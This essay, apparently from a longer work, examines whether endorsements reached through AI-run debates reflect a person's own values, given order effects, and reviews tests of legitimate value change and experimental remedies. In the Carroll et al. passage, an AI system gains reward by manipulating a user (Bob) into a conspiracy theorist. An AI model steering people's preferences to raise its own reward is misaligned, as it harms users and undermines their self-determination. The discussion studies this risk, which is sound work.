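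Even if all three premises are true, step 4 doesn't make the endorsement worthless. Suppose there are three draft charters, which give future people equal weight, half weight or no weight, and on every fair path the panel member endorses either equal weight or half weight. The speaking order may explain why she chose equal weight over half weight, but her rejection of no weight comes from her, since it holds on every fair path. Her endorsement of equal weight therefore speaks for her as a rejection of no weight, but not as a preference over half weight.

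Someone who saw only her one endorsement would learn only that at least one fair path leads her to accept equal weight. That is still informative, because there are charters that no honest argument would bring her to accept. If nine out of ten fair debates would lead her to equal weight, the verdict depends much more on her, and less on the process, than if five out of ten would.

### Two copies of one judge

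Imagine that someone makes an exact copy of the panel member the night before the debate. Call the two women Ruth and Clare. They hear the same speeches, but the supporter of equal weight opens in Ruth's debate and the opponent opens in Clare's. Ruth endorses a charter that gives living people a prior claim, and Clare endorses one that gives future people equal weight. Each then reads the other's transcript.

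Ruth and Clare each learn that someone who was exactly like them the day before heard the same speeches and disagrees, but neither finds a new argument there. Each can equally dismiss the other's verdict as an order effect.

Ruth and Clare are still in different positions after reading the transcripts, because each has now met the speeches in both orders, but Ruth began with one order and Clare with the other. In the belief-adjustment model, with a single speech of strength 0.6 on each side, Ruth's belief in equal weight was 0.32 after her debate and Clare's was 0.68. If they react to the transcripts as strongly as they did to the speeches, Ruth moves to 0.65 and Clare to 0.35, so they swap verdicts. If a second reading has half the effect, they end at 0.46 and 0.54, close together but still on opposite sides of 0.5.

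Moral realists believe that there is a truth about how much future people count, whatever anyone thinks. They treat an endorsement more as evidence of that truth than as self-expression, and path dependence as a sign that the judge is unreliable. If one of two opposite verdicts is correct, each judge whose verdict reverses with the order is right after one order and wrong after the other. If this is true of a share r of judges, the whole group's average accuracy over both orders is at most 1 − r/2. In the experiment about the man selling a faulty car, order reversed at least 22 per cent of judgments, which would limit average accuracy to 89 per cent.

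*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a broader argument of this kind, which uses the evolutionary origins of people's values to cast doubt on those values. The argument from order is narrower, because it counts only against verdicts that would be reversed if the arguments came in a different order. It is also easier to test, because experimenters can repeat a debate with the order reversed.

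On the realist view, Ruth and Clare should both become much less confident, since neither has any reason to think herself the better judge. Realists can also question whether step 3 matters, because one path might be better at leading people to the truth even if nothing in the panel member favours either path. But it is hard to find out which path is better, because there is no answer key for the charter.

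Constructivists hold that people partly make their values by choosing. On this view, there may have been no fact before the debate about whether the panel member gave future people equal weight. Ruth and Clare each settled the question for herself, much as two copies of a person might meet and marry different partners. Neither marriage would be a mistake, because a wedding vow is a commitment, not a report of an existing fact. Carlsmith similarly concluded that a person cannot simply look up what some idealised self would value, and has to create herself partly through her own choices.

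This is a good reply to the claim that the process overrode the panel member's values, because she had no settled value to override. It also explains how Ruth and Clare, the two people she became, could both stand by their verdicts after reading the transcripts. But if they made their values during the debates, we can't learn from either verdict what she valued beforehand. An AI system acting for her could rely only on what both charters contain, such as a ban on poisoning the water supply.

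The constructivist reply also depends on the panel member making a choice. People who marry usually know they are making a commitment, and they build a life around the decision. Someone who approves a clause at the end of an afternoon may think she is only reporting her opinion, and may never have to live with the result. Constructivism therefore gives more support to an endorsement a person has relied on for years than to one from a single session.

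### The novel that makes egoists

The altruist who reads Carlsmith's egoist novel already holds a value that the book would replace with egoism. Philosophers disagree about whether egoism would then be her own value.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires, and that someone acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. In later work he called this identifying with the desire, and he held that it doesn't matter how she came to identify with it. On this view, the reader who has become an egoist wants to be one, so the egoism is hers. Ruth's and Clare's verdicts are also their own if each of them identifies with hers.

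An advantage of Frankfurt's view is that it allows people's values to be their own even when those values have outside causes. Everyone's values come from parents, friends and chance, so a theory that disqualified such values would leave nobody with any of their own. But the view has trouble with brainwashing. In an example by Alfred Mele, a dean wants a relaxed philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he has brainwashers implant Ann's values in her overnight. Beth wakes up fully identifying with her new values. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their values are now alike, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

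The novel does not obviously bypass the reader's reasoning, since the reader follows the story, imagines the characters' lives and finds egoism attractive. An order effect may do worse than the novel by Mele's standard. Ruth could consider each speech and reject it, but the order of the speeches affected her through attention and memory, without giving her anything to consider. The process can therefore partly bypass the judge's reasoning even when the speeches are honest. This is still far from implanting values overnight, because most of what influenced Ruth was argument.

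John Christman (1991) tests a desire by whether the person resisted the process that gave it to her, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must be able to answer without self-deception or anything else interfering with her ability to reflect. Ruth might well have resisted if she had noticed that the order of the speeches was changing her mind. Clare might have too, so the theory could count against both verdicts without favouring either.

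The novel's reader may answer differently depending on when she considers the question. On page 1, she would resist becoming an egoist. By page 200, she may be glad the book is changing her, an attitude the book has produced. A historical theory needs someone to judge the history, and the process being judged may already have changed that person.

Another possible test is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. If so, its success is little evidence for what she now believes. Order effects fail this test to some extent, since the same speeches in a different order led Ruth and Clare to opposite verdicts. The novel may pass, because it works through its particular content and might not work for another cause. But Carlsmith noted that people can become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that attachment illegitimate. The test also seems too easy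 for the novel to pass, at least from an altruist's point of view.

### Why later approval cannot settle the matter

A simple way to avoid these disputes would be to ask the person afterwards whether she is glad about what happened. Governments face a similar problem with nudges, which present a choice in a way that makes one option more likely to be chosen without removing any others. Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test is hypothetical and concerns what the person would say after the nudge if she had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits.

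The test works reasonably well if a person's values stay the same. Someone who wants a long life and picks a salad because it is at the top of the menu can later judge whether it served her aim. In Pettigrew's problem case, a man prefers to remain childless, and the government nudges him into adopting a child. He bonds with the child and comes to prefer being a parent, as he had predicted. He is glad about the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed him towards something he did not want and changed what he wanted.

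Pettigrew links the test to what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Adapting one of her examples, he describes a woman called Deborah who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, a virus will give her child an extremely high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. She can avoid the risk by waiting three months. If she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but her future gladness is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

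In these cases the approval results from the change, so it cannot be independent evidence that the change was good. A process that makes someone value X will usually also make her glad she went through it, since it led her to pursue X. In Carlsmith's extreme example, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips describes the experience as seeing the light. Some changes produced by AI systems last for weeks, but for the same reason, this does not show that people would have wanted them.

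Later regret is more informative than a lack of regret. If the panel member wishes the debate had not changed her mind, she rejects the change even when judging it by the views the debate left her with. A lack of regret doesn't show that the process was sound, because those same views may be why she doesn't regret it.

Both Ruth and Clare may be glad that they heard the debates they did. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) puts cases like this in a separate category, where people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or where their later preferences depend on the nudge. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions where people might be happy either way. It suggests that measuring people's welfare might settle some of these cases, though it may be impossible to compare such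 different lives. Settling the charter case this way would be even harder, since which clause a panel member endorses may not affect their own welfare.

Asking people both before and after would at least rule out the nudge towards adoption. But it would not distinguish Ruth from Clare, because the panel member might have been content with either speaking order before the debate, and afterwards each copy is content with hers. Pettigrew rejects this test too, and develops another from his earlier work on choices that change a person's values.

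### Tests for legitimate value change

An AI system that only avoided changing people's values would also prevent them from learning. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. This is also the central claim of her essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*.

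Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it happens, not by whether the new values are good. In one example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult that reveres it uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. They end with the same taste, but Daniel directed the change and could have stopped at any time. Finley comes to love jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it, and Ammann considers this change only partly legitimate. She presents self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimacy.

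A judge who can stop the debate, ask questions or hear the speeches again is more like Daniel than Elsa. But she can only correct for influences she notices, and an order effect may feel just like being persuaded.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. In the model, an AI system's actions affect both the world and the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores the AI's actions. These functions can score the same action differently, so someone has to decide which of them should count.

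In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Its total is positive by the third step, which gives it a reason to convert him.

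Scoring everything by his final preferences is worse, because it ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues think developers usually do something similar when they train chatbots on human ratings, since raters compare responses after reading them. Debate has a related risk, because training rewards a debater for what the judge thinks at the end.

Relying on the original preferences is not safe either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Scoring by original preferences can also preserve values that a person would have good reason to outgrow.

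Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. The most cautious, which is one of their own, starts from a condition called unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable state θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored in state θ. In other words, every version of the person that the AI could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, because his original self objects. It also stops the system from doing anything at all if the possible selves disagree enough.

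*Constructive Alignment* criticises this condition as too conservative, since doing nothing always meets it. The paper instead proposes five limits on how an AI system may influence people:

- It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should still endorse what happened, judged by her preferences at the end.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
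- The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The requirement of later endorsement has the weakness already described, but the limit on how far preferences may move provides some protection. How much depends on the baseline for measuring that movement, which the paper leaves open. If the baseline is no debate at all, a strict limit would prevent good arguments from persuading anyone. The same debate in the opposite order might be a more useful baseline, because the limit would then restrict the effect of order but not the effect of the arguments.

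The table shows how some of these tests apply to the two hard cases, assuming that the question stays open without a debate and that Ruth and Clare would each prefer an open question to the other's charter.

| Test | Ruth's and Clare's debates | The novel |
|---|---|---|
| Later approval | Both pass | Passes |
| Approval by the original self | No answer, because she was undecided | Fails |
| Every reachable self prefers it to inaction | Both fail | Fails |
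| The person directs the change and can stop it | Both pass, unless unnoticed order effects count against them | Passes if she chose to read it and could stop |
| Limited change from a no-influence baseline | Both pass or both fail | Probably fails |

The tests give different results for the novel, and choosing between them requires a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if someone tells a different story about the same mathematical model. None of the tests in the table favours Ruth over Clare, because they assess how a person's values changed, and the two women's values changed in matching ways from the same starting point. Tests of legitimacy can rule out bad debates, but they can't settle which verdict to accept when two equally good debates lead to opposite ones.

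### When the organiser can foresee the verdict

Suppose the organiser of Clare's debate knew that she would endorse equal weight if the supporter spoke last, and so chose that order. Every speech was true. Clare reasoned as she would have if a coin toss had produced the same order, so the organiser's foresight may seem to make no difference.

An endorsement is weaker evidence of a stable view when an organiser can predict how each judge responds to the order of arguments and choose the order accordingly, even if no judge hears anything false. Imagine 100 judges, of whom 40 would endorse the clause in either order and 30 would reject it in either order. Of the other 30, 15 side with whoever speaks last and 15 with whoever speaks first. Any fixed order then produces 55 endorsements, and 40 of those 55 judges (73 per cent) would have endorsed the clause in the other order too. An organiser who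 picked the best order for each judge would get 70 endorsements, but only 40 of those 70 judges (57 per cent) would have endorsed the clause in either order.

If the organiser steers the judges because he believes in equal weight, a realist could add that the extra endorsements mostly reflect his opinion. They would be worth something if he were wise, but the panel's purpose was to find out what other people thought.

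Foresight also affects how the organiser treats Clare. If he presents himself as neutral but chooses the order of the speeches to get a particular verdict, the debate fails the standard of honesty even if every speech meets it. Clare might accept that chance decided a close question for her, but still reasonably object if someone else decided it and let her think she had decided it herself.

An organiser may also foresee the verdict without trying to bring it about. Some speech has to come first, and it has the same effect even if the organiser ignores the prediction. If Clare's later preferences depend on the order, the organiser cannot use those preferences to choose the order, as Sunstein points out about nudges. The organiser needs some other basis for choosing, such as a coin toss or a request she made in advance.

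He could also tell her what he predicts and why he chose the order. If she is content to go ahead and reaches the same verdict, he has not steered her without her knowledge. But telling her could change the verdict, because, as Pettigrew notes, people who learn of a nudge may resist it or choose at random to avoid feeling fooled. A change would suggest that the original verdict depended partly on her not knowing.

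## How to measure path dependence and what reduces it

An organiser can foresee how speaking order will affect a verdict only if someone has measured the effect. In the basic experiment, researchers choose a proposal and two honest, reasonable paths to a verdict on it. They randomly assign each judge to one path and compare the share of each group that endorses the proposal. The paths can differ only in order, only in wording, or in content. When they differ in content, the AI systems hold two separate debates under the same rules.

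Researchers also need to repeat some questions to estimate response noise, and to question everyone again after several weeks. The follow-up should compare the two groups with each other, because researchers who compare judges with their own earlier ratings could mistake regression to the mean for a lasting change. Even if the gap between the groups has closed by then, it would still have affected a panel that voted on the day of the first ratings.

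A useful experiment covers several debates about several clauses, because an order effect in a single debate might come from one speech that happens to make a poor opening.

### Splitting the variation in verdicts

Judges' ratings of a clause differ for several reasons, which a simple model separates. The rating that a person gives after a path is

rating = overall average + person + path + person-by-path + noise.

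- The person term is how much more or less she supports the clause than other judges do, averaged over the paths.
- The path term is how far that path moves the average judge.
- The person-by-path term is how far the path moves her beyond its effect on the average judge.
- The noise term is what changes when she answers again after the same path.

If judges get their paths at random and the noise is unrelated to the other terms, the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of four parts, one for each term.

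Path dependence includes both the path and the person-by-path parts, but comparing group averages detects only the path part. Suppose there are 100 judges whose verdicts contain no noise. Twenty-five always endorse the clause, 25 always reject it, 25 endorse it only if its supporter speaks last, and 25 only if its supporter speaks first. In each order, half of the judges endorse the clause, so the averages show no order effect, even though order decides the verdict of 50 judges. If endorsement counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the variance is 0.25, with half from the person part, half from the person-by-path part, and none from the path part.

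The person-by-path part is the hardest to estimate. Repeating a question after the same path separates out the noise, but the judge's steady answer still combines her general view with her response to that path. If each judge hears debates on many clauses, some with the supporter last and others with the opponent last, researchers can see whether she regularly sides with the last speaker. This still wouldn't show whether order decided her verdict on the clause about future people.

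### Why the experiment gives only a range

To find out whether order decided one judge's verdict, researchers would have to send her through each path with no memory of the other. But after the first path she remembers the speeches, and she may repeat her answer to look consistent. A gap of several months would weaken her memory, but her views might change in the meantime for other reasons. Comparing people who took different paths avoids this problem, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such comparisons alone can't accurately show the extent of framing effects. The same is true of order effects.

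In an invented example, 62 per cent of judges endorse the clause when its supporter speaks last, and 48 per cent endorse it when its opponent does. Many different populations of judges would produce these two figures, and the table shows the extremes per 100 judges.

| | Endorse in both orders | Only if supporter is last | Only if opponent is last | Reject in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest depend on order | 48 | 14 | 0 | 38 |
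| Most depend on order | 10 | 52 | 38 | 0 |

The share of judges whose verdict depends on the order therefore lies between 14 and 90 per cent. It would be exactly 14 per cent if the order never led anyone to side with the first speaker. That assumption is risky because the experiments have found primacy as well as recency.

Researchers can narrow the range if they know what judges thought before the debate. Suppose the same 100 judges gave their opinions beforehand, as follows.

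| Opinion before | Judges | Endorse, supporter last | Endorse, opponent last | Verdict depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 40 | 36 | 36 | 0 to 8 |
| Undecided | 30 | 23 | 9 | 14 to 28 |
| Against | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 48 | 14 to 42 |

The upper limit falls from 90 to 42 because few of the judges who started with an opinion can have depended on the order. The range is still wide, and we can't tell from it which judges depended on the order.

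These ranges ignore sampling error. With 100 judges per order, the 14-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 28 points. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more judges. The corrected framing effect would produce a gap of about nine points on a close question, and an experiment would need roughly 480 judges per path to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

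### How much people change their answers anyway

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, sacrificing one person would save five. Each participant read the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed. On a typical dilemma, 49 per cent of people changed their rating, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share who switched sides ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma.

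Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. When 241 of the same people judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again. Less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that people's judgments of dilemmas and their answers to two questionnaires about their moral views were similarly stable. The general statements in a charter may therefore be no more stable than judgments of dilemmas.

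Noise also depends on how close the choice is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. The 52 people analysed in the larger study gave their own usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on average for three choices where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time for three controversial ones. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). People were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by their own apparent priorities. Instability may be higher than these figures suggest, because 30 of the 82 recruits gave too few answers to include, and the people who stayed may have been steadier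 than most.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the choices, which gives a rough comparison of the person and noise parts. Models fitted to two sessions with the same person predicted the same choice of patient 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. However, the single-session models were fitted to much less data than the models used to compare different people, so they contained more error, and the comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves.

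Noise varies so much between questions that researchers should measure it on the clause they care about. They can have judges hear the same debate again a week later, some in the original order and others in the opposite order. If 14 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second reverse their verdicts, the change of order accounts for roughly 11 percentage points. Without the first group, researchers could mistake all 25 points for path dependence.

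### AI models as stand-in judges

Researchers can give a language model each path in a separate session, with no memory of the other, and repeat this hundreds of times, which they can't do with a person. They then see the model's verdicts on both paths and how much those verdicts vary between runs of the same path, so they can estimate path dependence directly instead of only putting bounds on it.

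Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They translated the six Polish criminal cases into English, ran each model 720 times under ordinary instructions, and compared their ratings with those of the original human participants. The table shows how much higher the average guilt rating (from 1 to 10) was when the incriminating half came second.

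| Judge | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all showed recency, and in all three the gap was larger with an interim rating. The human gap was about three times as large as GPT-5.2's or more, so testing the cases only on GPT-5.2 would have wrongly suggested that order hardly mattered. GPT-4o came closer to the human figures but responded differently to the interim rating. When the exonerating half came second, an interim rating lowered people's final ratings of guilt from 4.54 to 4.00 but raised GPT-4o's from 3.54 to 4.24.

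Bessis and colleagues also tried to reduce the order effect with instructions. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's gap by 0.32 points but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling it to be ready to justify its rating increased GPT-5.2's gap by 0.39 points. No instruction removed the effect in either model. An instruction that helps with one model may therefore fail with a later one, and these results give little reason to expect it to work on people.

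Running one model 720 times is more like questioning one judge 720 times than questioning 720 judges. The runs show path effects and noise but not the differences between people. Researchers could use several models or have one model play different characters, but they would have to check that these differ from one another the way people do.

Taking part in a debate may also make an AI judge more sensitive to order. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, then swapped the order of the answers. On one set of questions, a judge model kept the same verdict for 77 per cent of the pairs before any debate. After one round of argument with an AI critic, it kept the same verdict for 59 to 75 per cent, depending on the critic. Some of the changed verdicts may be ordinary variation between runs, and rating chatbot answers differs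 from judging values.

AI judges are probably most useful for screening. They could cheaply judge hundreds of debates and pick out those where order seems to matter, and researchers could then test those debates on people. To trust the screening, researchers would need evidence that debates with large order effects for the model also have large order effects for humans.

### Balancing the speakers

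The simplest remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the judges hear the speeches in one order and half in the other. In the invented example, 55 per cent would then endorse the clause, and neither side would gain on average from the organiser's choice of order. Counterbalancing adds almost no work if judges read the speeches on their own screens.

Counterbalancing makes the total fair to both sides, but it does not make any judge less dependent on order. If a judge endorses the clause only when its supporter speaks last, her verdict still depends on the order she is given, which is now set by chance instead of by the organiser. The share of such judges lies between 14 and 90 per cent, whether the order is fixed or random.

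If the whole panel hears a single debate, even the total no longer benefits from counterbalancing. A coin toss for the speaking order would then decide whether the clause passes with about 62 per cent or fails with about 48. Organisers who do counterbalance should publish both figures, because the average of 55 per cent doesn't show that the clause has a majority in only one order.

Simultaneous speeches remove the second speaker's advantage, but the evidence for that advantage comes from an AI judge, so the benefit for human judges is uncertain. The main drawback is that nobody can answer the final speeches, so a debater could save a doubtful claim for the end. Banning new points in the last round would help. Organisers would also need to counterbalance the order in which judges read the speeches.

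### Judging cases side by side

Comparing two cases on one screen makes it easier to notice a conflict between them. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested this with 1,313 people, who rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then rated them all again. The researchers summed the differences within the pairs to give each person an inconsistency score from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction per person |
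|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Cases side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Side by side, after seeing own first answers | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Looking at the cases a second time reduced inconsistency by itself, and seeing them together reduced it more. People in the last group also had to say whether their first answers were consistent, but the further reduction in that group could be due to chance (p = .07). Many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had acknowledged.

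However, people's judgments can be consistent with one another and still depend on the path taken to reach them. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) had people consider the switch and trapdoor cases together, which led them to reject the doctrine of double effect, which treats the two cases differently. Some approved of both actions because they save more lives, and others rejected both because they cause harm. Each person became more consistent, but the group may have become more polarised.

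Judging cases side by side is another path, and it may favour particular considerations. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, with 719 people, participants who rated cases separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when participants compared the two cases. The number of lives saved is easy to compare side by side, which may be why it counted for more.

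For the charter, the method works best for differences in wording. If the panel member sees both versions of the clause together, she can check whether they state the same rule. The method is less helpful for two long speeches, because she can't take them in at a glance.

### Recording a view before the debate

Organisers could ask the panel member for her opinion and her reasons before she hears any AI argument. This would preserve any of her reasons that the debate might crowd out. They could also see how far the debate moved her and narrow the range for the whole group.

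No experiment described here tested this remedy in a debate about values. The closest evidence is discouraging, because interim ratings roughly doubled the human order effect in the criminal cases. But those ratings came after half of the evidence, and an opinion given beforehand may work differently. The judge could end up defending that opinion, or a critic could target it if the AI systems can see it.

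Asking judges for their reasons without a verdict might keep most of the benefit while leaving them less committed to a position. Organisers could check this by asking a random half of the judges for reasons and comparing the order effect in the two halves. They should also avoid showing the answers to the debaters.

### Breaks and delay

Breaks should reduce any path dependence that comes from fatigue. Fatigue probably contributes more when judges vote on twenty clauses than when they judge one debate. Breaks are easy to add, but the clause that follows a break gains an advantage unless the agenda varies between judges.

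A longer delay might let the effect of the last speech fade, but it could equally leave the panel member with a conclusion whose reasons she has forgotten. The effects of the duty and consequence chatbots had only partly faded after two weeks, so organisers can't expect a delay of that length to undo the effect of one-sided content.

A verdict given after a delay is also subject to noise. If 14 per cent of judges would reverse within a week for no particular reason, a later verdict is not automatically better than an earlier one. Asking twice and treating a reversal as "undecided" makes better use of the time. However, people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues answered every question over the two weeks, and a panel that loses its busiest members represents the public less well.

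### Hearing the opposite path

Each judge could also hear the debate that the other group heard. If the two debates had different content, she would hear the considerations she missed. If they differed only in order, she might notice that a speech persuaded her less the second time.

Organisers can measure whether the second debate works by comparing the groups again afterwards. If the groups were 14 points apart after one debate and 4 points apart after both, the second debate removed most of the average difference. *Fallible but improvable* found gains from a second look, which is some reason for hope, although its participants reread short cases. The belief-adjustment model is less encouraging because it predicts that a second debate can make judges swap verdicts, as Ruth and Clare did.

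A judge who hears both debates still hears one of them first, and she spends twice as long listening. Organisers could instead tell her that 62 per cent endorsed the clause in one order and 48 per cent in the other. This takes a minute, and she learns that the question is close, but she also learns what other people think and may follow the larger group.

### Adopting only what survives several paths

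None of these remedies makes a judge's verdict independent of her path. Organisers can instead select clauses whose approval depends little on the path, by putting each clause to several separate panels and adopting it only if enough of them endorse it. The panels should hear different speakers, arguments and wordings as well as different orders. In the invented example, the clause would fail if it needed a majority in both orders. A ban on poisoning the water supply would probably pass, as would other clauses in the shared core, if there is one.

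How well this works depends on the rule. Suppose 90 per cent of panels would accept one clause and only 50 per cent would accept another, and the panels' verdicts are independent.

| Rule | Strong clause passes | Fragile clause passes |
|---|---|---|
| One panel endorses | 90% | 50% |
| All three panels endorse | 73% | 12.5% |
| At least four of five endorse | 92% | 19% |

Requiring all three panels to agree blocks most fragile clauses but also loses over a quarter of the strong ones. Requiring four out of five to agree keeps nearly all the strong clauses, but it takes two extra panels and lets through a few more of the fragile ones.

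The calculation fails if the panels are not independent. Debaters built on the same language model may choose similar arguments and overlook the same compromise, so a clause could survive five nearly identical debates. Using models from different developers and letting people write some of the speeches would help, but nobody can sample from every honest path.

A clause can also pass on every path because it is vague. Each panel might read "The adviser should consider future people" differently, so organisers would need to test what it implies in particular cases. A demanding standard for adoption also favours the government's existing rules, which may never have met such a standard themselves. The organisers could test those rules with the same panels, but if both the old rule and the new one failed, they would still have to decide which to use.
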